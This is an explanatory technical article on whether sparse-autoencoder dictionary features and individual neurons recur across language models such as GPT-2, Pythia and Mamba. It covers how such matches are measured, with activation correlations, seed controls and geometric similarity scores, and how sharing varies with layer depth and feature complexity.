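# Which kinds of dictionary features converge across language models, and at which layer depths

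## What it means for two language models to share a feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network represents each piece as a long list of numbers, and because training determines what those numbers stand for, nobody knows their meaning in advance. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, break the lists down into features, which are components that respond to something a person can recognise, such as an opening bracket or a reference to a month. When two separately trained models contain the same feature, a label written for one model can be used for the other, and the feature is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

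The universality hypothesis is the idea that language models widely share features. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, think its strongest form, in which every good model learns every feature, is unlikely to hold. It remains an open question which features recur, how far into the network they do, and how closely they match. The related Platonic representation hypothesis holds that models become more alike as they grow larger and more capable. The feature-by-feature comparisons published so far use open models of up to about 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

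### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It usually splits rare words into several tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives an example from earlier work, in which "Libertarian" becomes "Libert" and "arian". The model then replaces each token with a vector of fixed length. The vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70m, a small open model made for research, and 3,584 in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

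The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + F_l\big(x^{(l-1)}\big)$$

The update $F_l$ also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, which is how context gets in. Researchers call the running vector $x$ the residual stream and usually credit this view of transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so a much later layer can still use what an early layer wrote. *Talking Heads* traces one channel of this kind, a few directions in the stream that carry features from one layer to another.

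Models differ in their number of layers, so comparing them by layer number alone makes little sense. Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the model's total, makes layers comparable. For example, layer 13 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B are both at 0.5. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this measure. It compared the 12-layer transformer Pythia-160M with a 24-layer Mamba model, which has a different architecture, and found that a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia most often had its closest match around layer $2l$ of Mamba. Many papers count layers from 0, which matters in small models such as the six-layer Pythia-70m, where a shift of one layer changes the relative depth by a sixth.

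### From activations to a dictionary of features

Comparing the raw vectors of two models number by number is not useful, because the vectors may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the fortieth number in one model has no particular relation to the fortieth in the other. Comparing individual neurons is not much better. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it spreads each feature over many neurons, and one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

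The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a small second network that takes the residual stream vector $x$ for one token at one layer and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large learned dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula, the encoder, gives each of the $M$ dictionary entries a strength $f_i(x)$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero, either all the negative ones or all but the $k$ largest. The second formula, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Where $\sigma$ removes only negative values, training also penalizes the total strength, because otherwise too many entries would stay active. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality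 Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries for Pythia-70m with 32,768 entries, of which at most 16 are active on any one token and together approximate a vector of 512 numbers.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a dictionary feature as a pair of an encoder direction, which detects whether the feature is present in the residual stream, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds back when it is. One can therefore compare features by when they fire or by their decoder directions, and the two comparisons may not agree.

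Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model do not learn identical dictionaries, so a feature that seems to be missing from a second model may only be missing from that model's dictionary. Careful studies include a seed control, which repeats the comparison between models or SAEs that differ only in their random initialization and data order.

### Token-level, grammatical and abstract features

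Features differ in how much of the text they depend on. A token-level feature may fire only on the token "(". A grammatical feature may fire on the last comma of a list, whatever the list contains. An abstract feature may fire on passages that express a feeling of togetherness, in any words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from 1 to 5, based on ten texts on which the feature fired strongly. Their examples for the scale were the token "(" (1), mentions of "dog" in several spellings or languages (2), website addresses (3), return statements in code (4) and a feeling of togetherness (5). They left level 5 out of their chart because so few features received that rating.

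The difference between these kinds of features is one of degree, and researchers draw the line in different places. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that a sentence about buying apples, bananas and pears became one about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version and semantic otherwise, and they admit that the split is imperfect. By this test a feature for the single token "apples" is semantic, although it is at the very bottom of Wang's scale. The rubric in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) groups exact tokens, punctuation and local syntax together as surface rules, so the last-comma feature would probably be in the same group as the bracket feature. For Liu and Deng, a feature is "semantic" if its ten most closely associated tokens form a tight cluster, which often means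 spelling variants of one word, such as "http" and "HTTP". That is close to the opposite of what Chen and colleagues mean by the word. Results about semantic features in different papers may therefore be about different features.

The mix of features in a model changes with depth. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed four stages with fuzzy boundaries. In their account, early layers join word pieces into words and names, the next layers build features of the context that run from syntax towards meaning, the second half of the model turns these into candidate next tokens, and the last layer sharpens the choice. Liu and Deng later found that in dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise a particular input token are common in the first layers and rare after the first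 third, while features that promote a particular output token grow from almost none of the dictionary to more than half at the final layer. The exact shares depend on thresholds they chose, but the shape of the curves is fairly robust. In the Gemma-2 models, which use one table of token vectors for both input and output, both counts are high at the two ends and low in the middle. The shift can be large. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that in a medical model that reads sequences of clinical events rather than prose, 45.7% of features at layer 0 fired on a single type of token, while the average feature at layer 6 fired on 29.9 types. Late layers do not simply return to token-level features, because a late feature that promotes one token can fire on many different ones.

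### Three senses of "shared"

The plainest test of whether two models share a feature is to run both over the same text and see whether a feature of one fires where a feature of the other does. Write $a_i(t)$ for the strength of feature $i$ of model A on token $t$, and $b_j(t)$ for the strength of feature $j$ of model B. Their activation correlation is the Pearson correlation over all the tokens:

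$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(a_i(t)-\bar{a}_i\big)\big(b_j(t)-\bar{b}_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(a_i(t)-\bar{a}_i\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \big(b_j(t)-\bar{b}_j\big)^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_j$ are the average strengths. The correlation $r_{ij}$ is 1 when the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated. The best-match correlation of feature $i$ is its highest correlation with any feature of the other model, $m_i = \max_j r_{ij}$. Wang and colleagues computed this over a million tokens of web text and call it the max pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC).

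Features are inactive on most tokens, so the correlation between two features mostly reflects how often they activate on the same tokens. If two features each activate at a fixed strength on one token in a thousand, and 80% of their activations coincide, $r$ is almost exactly 0.8. Real features also vary in strength. Two features for the same abstract theme can activate on the same passages but most strongly on different ones, which lowers $r$. Wang and colleagues offer this as the reason complex features in their matched pairs mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A moderate correlation is therefore weak evidence that two abstract features differ in meaning.

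Best-match correlation is also one-directional, because the best partner of feature $i$ may itself have a better partner, and several features of model A can have the same best match in model B. The method assumes that both models split text into tokens at the same places, so most studies compare only models that share a tokenizer. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoid this restriction by aligning spans of tokens that spell out the same text. They still say that matching separately trained dictionaries pairs only a minority of features.

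Lan and colleagues use a different notion, in which two dictionaries agree if their features are arranged similarly. They cite earlier findings that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B, though the circle may be oriented differently in each model's space. They call features "correlated" when they fire on the same tokens, and "analogous" when they also belong to spaces whose geometry is significantly similar. To test for this, they pair features by activation correlation and stack the decoder directions of the two dictionaries in matching order. They score the result with SVCCA, which measures how well two paired sets of vectors line up after the best linear transformations, and with RSA, which compares the pairwise distances within each set. They use randomly shuffled pairings as the baseline. Because each score describes a whole set of pairs, it can show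 that a group of emotion features is arranged similarly in both models, but not whether a particular emotion feature has a counterpart.

In the remaining sense, two models share features if one dictionary works for both. Chen and colleagues use model stitching, in which they fit a matrix $P$ and an offset $b$ so that $h_A P + b$ approximates $h_B$, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' residual stream vectors for the same token. With a second map in the opposite direction, they can bring a vector from model B into A's space, apply A's dictionary and map the reconstruction back. A feature transfers well if it still fires on the same tokens and pushes the model towards the same predictions. Ognev and colleagues instead train a single dictionary on four models at once, with an encoder and a decoder for each, so that entry $i$ has its own direction in every model. If a training run selects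 the active entries jointly for all four models, those entries fire together by construction, so sharing can be an artefact of the design. Results from runs that select entries separately for each model are more informative, and Ognev and colleagues report both.

### Why the early evidence seems to conflict

If token-level features match best across models, and early layers contain the most of them, then early layers should match best and the match should weaken with depth. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in 2024. Their feature pairs with a best-match correlation close to 1 were mostly for individual tokens, including word endings, digits and punctuation marks, and scores fell across the whole distribution from layers 0–2 of Pythia-160M to layers 9–11.

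The best-known result on depth comes from Lan and colleagues, who compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m. Their SVCCA and RSA similarity scores were highest between middle layers, lower between late layers, and much lower between early ones. At layer 0, the scores did not differ significantly from those of random pairings. Scores for the Gemma models also rose toward the middle layers and fell in the later ones.

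Whether two models appear to share features can depend on the measure. A thousand single-token features could fire identically in two models while their directions had no common arrangement. The activation correlations would then be near 1 and the geometric similarity scores near zero. Lan and colleagues found layer pairs with fairly high correlations and almost no similarity of arrangement.

A second difference is that Lan and colleagues filtered the feature pairs before scoring them. They removed pairs in which a feature's strongest activations fell on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, because these pairs lowered the scores. They also dropped cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. Wang and colleagues found punctuation features among those at the top of their ranking, so the early layers may score low partly because the filter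 removes much of what they have in common. Lan and colleagues suggest instead that early layers hold little meaningful content to compare. Both explanations could be true, and distinguishing them would require applying both measures to the same dictionaries at every layer, with and without the filter.

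## GPT-2 neurons and one-layer dictionaries: the first counts of shared units

Researchers counted shared units in simpler settings before they had dictionaries for every layer of a model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) matched the dictionaries of two one-layer models. Three months later, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons instead of dictionaries, across models of 12 and 24 layers. Wang and colleagues later based their best-match correlation partly on the neuron study.

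### Counting shared neurons in GPT-2

A neuron is one unit of the feed-forward block (MLP) inside each transformer layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream vector $x$, after rescaling, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $g$:

$$a_j = g\big(w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot x + b_j\big)$$

The layer then adds the neuron's output direction $w^{\text{out}}_j$, multiplied by $a_j$, to the residual stream. Like a dictionary feature, a neuron has one direction for detecting and one for writing, but the model's architecture fixes the number of neurons.

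Gurnee and colleagues used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M. The copies of each model differed only in their random seeds. The researchers chose this setting to get a rough upper limit on how many neurons models share, since models that also differ in architecture or training data should share fewer. They ran the models over 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron of one copy with every neuron of the other four.

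With tens of thousands of candidates, almost any neuron will find a partner with some correlation. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons and looked for the best match again. The mixtures keep roughly the same information as the layer but destroy its individual neurons. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the four other models:

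$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j r^{(m)}_{ij} - \max_j \bar{r}^{(m)}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $r^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the activation correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{r}^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the correlation with the random mixture $j$. A neuron counted as universal if its $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.27%) counted as universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron that had a good partner in one copy usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by 0.105 on average. Partners also tended to be at similar depths, and Wang and colleagues later found the same for dictionary features.

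Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cutoff has no principled basis, and a later study found that the share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens and scoring each pair of models separately. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.71% of neurons passed at a cutoff of 0.5, compared with 11.33% at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6. A quarter of the way through, 4.74% had already passed at 0.5, so most universal neurons appear early. More than 80% of universal neurons, and more than 90% of those in the last two layers, were still universal at the next checkpoint.

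When Nandan and colleagues switched off the universal neurons, the model's predictions changed substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. Switching off all the others reportedly changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small makes nearly the same predictions without about 95% of its neurons. That would be surprising enough to call for a replication, ideally one that switches off equal numbers of universal and other neurons.

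### Families of universal neurons and their layers

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains. The table lists the main families, with layers counted from 0.

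| Family | What the neuron responds to | Where the family is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Single words and letters | One word or word part, or one letter | First two layers |
| Position | How far into the text a token is, whatever the token | Layers 0–2 |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular part of the network |
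| Meaning | Topics, places, kinds of document | No depth given |

Single-word neurons were the most common family. Some distinguish a word standing alone from the same letters inside a longer word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that fired most strongly on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens beginning with it. These neurons are slightly puzzling, because the model's table of token vectors already identifies each token before the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the table lacks room for all the information the model needs about a token, and that the early neurons extend it.

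The semantic neurons include one that fires in medical text and others that fire on places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Many fire on any non-English text. Single neurons for abstract features can therefore recur across models, at least across random seeds.

In later layers, a neuron's role is easier to identify from its effect on the output than from the text it fires on. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much each neuron directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers act on a group of related tokens. One raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Neurons that promote a group become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons outnumber them at the very end. The suppressing neurons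 often fire when the next token does belong to the group they suppress, so they may reduce overconfidence in the prediction produced by earlier neurons.

The same layout appeared in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and, with few differences, in five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike the correlations, this comparison does not match individual neurons, so two models could have the same proportion of promoting neurons in a layer without having any of those neurons in common.

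These families do not establish that token-level units recur more reliably than abstract ones, because Gurnee and colleagues sorted only the neurons that had already passed the cutoff. Their results show that many universal neurons respond to single words, but not what share of all single-word neurons are universal. The tests also favour simple neurons, because a program can easily check whether a token is "on", while testing for a theme requires someone to invent labels first. For topics, the researchers relied on the source of each document and on hand-labelled clusters of words, and they say that this left many interpretable neurons unclassified.

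The effect of model size is also unclear. GPT-2 small had more than three times the share of universal neurons that GPT-2 medium had, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow. However, Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small and had almost the same share as GPT-2 medium, so size alone does not explain the difference. GPT-2 small also contains more near-duplicate neurons. By contrast, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions become more similar again late in training, after a period of divergence, while smaller models' predictions do not. Predictions also converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words. Models can make similar predictions without having similar neurons, so neither result settles how size affects the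 sharing of features.

### Why single neurons match poorly

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to match across models. In one of the models that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Suppose a neuron in a second model fires on Korean text and three kinds of text that don't activate the first neuron. If all these kinds are rare and equally common, and both neurons fire at a fixed strength, only a quarter of each neuron's activations coincide with the other's, and their correlation is about 0.25. Comparing the neurons would therefore show a poor match, even though both models detect Korean.

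Such mixtures can lower a model's loss even when no shortage of neurons forces features to share them, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron.

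The example also shows why models trained from different seeds learn different neurons. Four contexts can form two pairs in three ways, and all three give the same loss. Nothing in training makes two models learn the same pairing, and neurons with different pairings have a correlation of exactly zero.

The universal neurons in GPT-2 look like exceptions to this mixing. They are inactive on most tokens and occasionally fire very strongly, as a neuron that responds to one specific thing would. For other neurons, the input to the nonlinear function usually follows something close to a bell curve.

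Neurons are more useful inside a single model than this might suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the units that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, which is as compact as an explanation built from SAE features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the combined output of the feed-forward block instead of the neurons' own activations. Arora and colleagues did not match neurons across models, so a neuron that matters in one model may have no counterpart in another.

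### Matching the dictionaries of two one-layer models

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers, each with 512 neurons, on the same data with different seeds. They then trained an SAE with 4,096 dictionary entries on each model's neuron activations, whereas most later studies use the residual stream. For each feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second with the highest activation correlation over about 41 million tokens.

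The median best-match correlation was 0.72 for features and, by the same procedure, 0.46 for neurons. Part of this gap may arise because each feature had eight times as many possible partners as each neuron and the study, unlike Gurnee and colleagues, subtracts no baseline. Without that baseline, the 0.46 does not contradict the finding that only 1–5% of GPT-2 neurons are universal.

A feature for Arabic script in the first model matched one in the second with a correlation of 0.91. The first model's closest neuron to this feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic was only a small part of what it fired on. The feature's direction involved at least 27 neurons to a noticeable degree, so someone who looked only at neurons would have missed it. Features for Hebrew and for DNA sequences both matched at 0.92, and one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text,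 matched at 0.85. Bricken and colleagues chose these examples because they are easy to test.

"Towards Monosemanticity" also compared features by their effect on the output. In a one-layer model, each feature raises or lowers the score of every possible next token by an amount roughly proportional to how strongly the feature fires. These amounts are called logit weights, and two features can be compared by correlating their weights across the vocabulary. For the Arabic features the correlation was only 0.23. Both features strongly promote Arabic characters, but they also have many small and apparently random effects on unrelated tokens, which dominate the correlation. In the most extreme case, two features that fire on the abbreviation of a journal name had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their logit weights. Both promote the full stop that comes next,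 but their effects on other tokens have little in common.

Bricken and colleagues therefore devised a measure that counts only effects on tokens that actually occur. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i(t)$ on token $t$, and $v_i(t')$ is its logit weight for the token $t'$ that follows, its score at that point in the text is

$$s_i(t) = f_i(t)\,v_i(t')$$

Correlating these scores across the text gave results close to the plain activation correlations, and they concluded that activation correlation is a good stand-in for both kinds of similarity in their models. Some of this agreement is automatic, because $f_i(t)$ is part of the score, so the score and the activation are both zero wherever a feature is inactive. In a deeper model, later layers can also change a feature's effect on the output, so a simple list of weights no longer describes it.

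Bricken and colleagues suggest that a low match may mean either that the two models learned different features or that their dictionaries divided the same features differently. A dictionary of 512 entries had one base64 feature, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. If the second model's dictionary had divided base64 differently, all three features could have matched poorly even though both models recognise base64.

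In one control, they shuffled the weights of a trained model, which removes what the model has learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. The dictionary still contained many features for single tokens, such as "file" and the full stop, but they could make little sense of its other features. Any model has to receive its tokens in some form, and an SAE can pick them out even if the model has learned nothing. A near-perfect match between two single-token features is therefore weaker evidence that training has led two models to the same solution than an equally good match between two context features.

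Bricken and colleagues also looked for their features in earlier publications. They found counterparts for base64, capital letters and places such as Canada and Australia, but nothing clearly like the emotion neurons that other researchers had reported in a model of images and text. A model as small as theirs may lack many abstract features that larger ones have. They also compared features only by their descriptions and did not compute correlations.

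The dictionary study used a one-layer model, so it could not show whether features match better early or late in a network. Gurnee and colleagues studied models with multiple layers, but without dictionaries they could describe only the few neurons that happened to respond to one thing in every copy of the model. The neuron method also fails when the architectures differ. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the neurons of Pythia-160M and those of Mamba.

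## Pythia and Mamba: features tied to single tokens match most closely

Dictionaries let researchers compare models whose neurons don't correspond to one another. In an October 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues matched the features of Pythia-160M, a transformer, with those of Mamba-130M, a state space model. If models that process text so differently share features, those features cannot depend on the transformer's design.

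In a transformer, a step called attention lets each token draw directly on any earlier token. Mamba has no attention. Each of its layers keeps a state, a summary of fixed size of the text so far, and updates it at every token:

$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\,h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, and $c_i$ blends that token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it. The factor $F_a(c_i)$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and $F_b(c_i)$ is what the new token contributes. The layer reads from this state and adds its result to a residual stream, so an SAE can be fitted to Mamba the same way as to Pythia.

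The two models are otherwise similar. They use the same tokenizer, were trained on the same public text collection (the Pile), and have residual stream vectors of 768 numbers.

### Average matches and two seed controls

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 entries after every layer of both models, which gave about 295,000 Pythia features and 590,000 Mamba features. They searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature. The best-match correlation averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia features had a match above 0.95.

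Wang and colleagues ran two seed controls. The average was 0.76 when they searched a second Pythia-160M, trained from a different seed on reordered data, and 0.81 when they searched a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. So 0.19 of the 0.26 gap between the Mamba result and a perfect score already appears between two dictionaries for the same network. Retraining the network accounts for another 0.05 and changing its architecture for 0.02. Dictionary training is a known source of disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B reappeared when the dictionary was retrained from another seed.

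The version that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 takes its main figures from the text collection SlimPajama instead of OpenWebText. These figures are lower, with the share of features that have a match above 0.95 falling to just over 25%. The published version also reports variants of the SlimPajama experiment that each change one thing, shown in the table from the third row down.

| Set-up | Pythia to Mamba | Between Pythia seeds | Between SAE seeds |
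|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (the 2024 figures) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SlimPajama (the 2025 main figures) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Sparsity penalty doubled | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Dictionary size doubled | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest entries | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models of 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

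The order of the three columns never changes, and the gap between the first two stays between 0.02 and about 0.055. The absolute scores vary much more. Switching to a different kind of SAE lowers the SAE seed control by 0.08, more than the effect of architecture in any row. The average of 0.74 therefore describes only two models, one type of dictionary and one collection of text, and it means little without the controls.

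Chance explains little of the agreement between features. The published version repeats the search using random SAEs with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the Mamba dictionaries, and the average match for these random SAEs stays below 0.2. It also reports an average best match of 0.291 between Pythia's and Mamba's neurons, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline, so the neurons match poorly but better than chance.

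Three aspects of the search make the agreement look somewhat better than it is. First, there are twice as many candidate features in Mamba as in the second Pythia model, which may hide part of the effect of architecture. Second, several Pythia features can be matched to the same Mamba feature. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) uses both this kind of matching and a one-to-one assignment, which can only lower the average. Third, the same feature can appear in the dictionaries of many layers, because the residual stream carries information forward. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that single-token features persist across layers more strongly than features that respond to several unrelated things. The 30% is a share of dictionary entries, so a feature for one common word may be counted several times.

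### Complexity and best-match correlation

Wang and colleagues manually inspected features with both good and bad matches, whereas the GPT-2 neuron study sorted only neurons that had already passed a cutoff. Pairs of single-token features scored close to 1, most pairs of complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and the features with the lowest scores were mostly uninterpretable.

For example, a feature for the phrase "more or less" at layer 6 of Pythia matches one for the same phrase at layer 12 of Mamba with a correlation of 0.83. Two features for the word "in" have a correlation of only 0.68. According to GPT-4o's descriptions, one fires when "in" introduces a place, while the other also fires when it introduces a time. A Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual works, such as hymns and treatises, is paired with a Mamba feature for long words related to books, videos and events, and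 their correlation is 0.36.

To test the pattern on more features, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o's complexity ratings, which run from 1 (single tokens) to 4. GPT-4o based each rating on ten 17-token snippets and the feature's strength on every token. They then plotted the distribution of best-match correlations at each level. Simpler features tended to have higher correlations, both in the comparison with Mamba and in the one with the second Pythia. They call this a clear correlation but give no coefficient, so the evidence is a trend across four overlapping distributions.

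The trend is weaker between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia, where features rated 1 have a lower average match than features rated 2. Most of the disadvantage of complex features appears only when the model changes, which suggests that they are not simply harder for an SAE to learn the same way twice.

GPT-4o's ratings explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of 64 of the features, a correlation of about 0.54. Random errors of this size would blur the differences between levels, so the real trend could be steeper than the plotted one. Some error may also be systematic, because GPT-4o saw only the snippets on which a feature fired most strongly, and strong activations also dominate a Pearson correlation. A feature that fires strongly on one token and weakly on a wider theme could therefore receive both a low complexity rating and a high correlation.

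For the uninterpretable features, GPT-4o rated how consistent the snippets were. A correlation of about 0.2 nearly separated the features with a consistent pattern from those without one. That is also roughly where the random SAEs end up. Features below this level give little information about whether the two models share concepts, since nobody can say what concept, if any, they stand for. (The human experts agreed with GPT-4o even less here: its scores explained 17% of the variation in their ratings of 32 features.)

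*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extends the result from the shuffled one-layer model to deeper transformers, where SAEs can find simple single-token features even when the weights are random. Wang and colleagues' baseline uses random SAEs rather than untrained models, so it cannot show how many of the near-perfect single-token matches depend on training.

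### How two features for one theme can correlate at 0.5

A small example shows how far uneven strength, Wang and colleagues' explanation for the moderate scores of complex features, can lower a correlation. Suppose a feature in each model fires on the same three tokens out of six, but with different strengths:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in model A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
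| Strength in model B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both features have an average strength of 1. Subtracting it leaves deviations of 2, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1 for A and 0, 1, 2, −1, −1, −1 for B. The products of these deviations add up to 4, and the squares add up to 8 for each feature, so

$$r = \frac{4}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{8}} = 0.5$$

The two features agree completely about which tokens belong to the theme. They disagree only about which token is the best example of it.

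Real features are inactive on nearly every token, which changes the figure. Their average strengths are then close to zero, and the correlation is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{\sum_t a(t)\,b(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t a(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b(t)^2}}$$

With the same three active tokens among a million, $r$ is $10/14$, or about 0.71. More lopsided strengths lower it further, and strengths of 6, 2, 1 against 1, 2, 6 give 0.39. Uneven strength alone can therefore produce scores throughout the range in which Wang and colleagues found most of the complex pairs. The strengths of a feature for the token "(" can vary less, because its occurrences are much alike.

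But real differences in meaning can produce the same scores. Suppose a Pythia feature fires at a fixed strength on passages about four equally common kinds of artwork, and the best Mamba feature fires on only one of them. Their correlation is also 0.5, although Mamba may have no feature for the general theme. The two "in" features also differ in breadth. If the broader one fires on times as often as on places, the expected correlation is about 0.71, close to the 0.68 that Wang and colleagues measured. A mid-range score can therefore come from one shared theme or from two overlapping ones.

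One way to separate these cases is to record only whether each feature fires, not how strongly. The two features in the six-token example would then match perfectly, and the two artwork features would not. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) does this with the middle layers of Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70m, over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. It uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Of 12,288 Mamba features, all but three had a best match above 0.35, which the paper calls strong alignment.

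The overlap scores don't support that description. The highest was 0.41, so even the closest pair disagreed on more than half of the tokens where either feature fired. Features for single tokens should score close to 1. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their threshold from the range of scores they observed and left a comparison with random pairs to future work. That comparison matters because features that fire on many tokens overlap by chance. If a Pythia feature fires on every token, its overlap with a Mamba feature that fires on 40% of tokens is exactly 0.4, whatever the Mamba feature responds to. They also counted every activation above zero, however weak, which could make many features seem to fire often. The study therefore does not settle whether abstract features match better when activation strength is ignored.

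A delay in firing could also lower correlations. Wang and colleagues studied how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, correctly predicting "B" after "A B … A". They replaced parts of the model's internal signals and measured how the score of the right answer changed. The state at layer 17 mattered most, and information about B entered it one token after B itself. Transformers show no such delay. If some of Mamba's dictionary features also fire one token late, a correlation computed token by token would miss them. Wang and colleagues did not test their features for this.

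### Subtracting the seed control

Wang and colleagues' own answer to the problem of uneven strength is a subtraction. For each Pythia feature $i$, they take its best match in Mamba and subtract its best match in the second Pythia:

$$\Delta_i = m_i^{\text{Mamba}} - m_i^{\text{Pythia}'}$$

A complex feature should lose about the same amount of correlation to uneven strength in both comparisons. If a feature for a theme reaches 0.5 in Mamba and 0.5 in the second Pythia, $\Delta_i$ is 0, and the change of architecture has not lowered its correlation. In the published figures, $\Delta_i$ is between −0.05 and 0.05 for more than 60% of Pythia features, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%.

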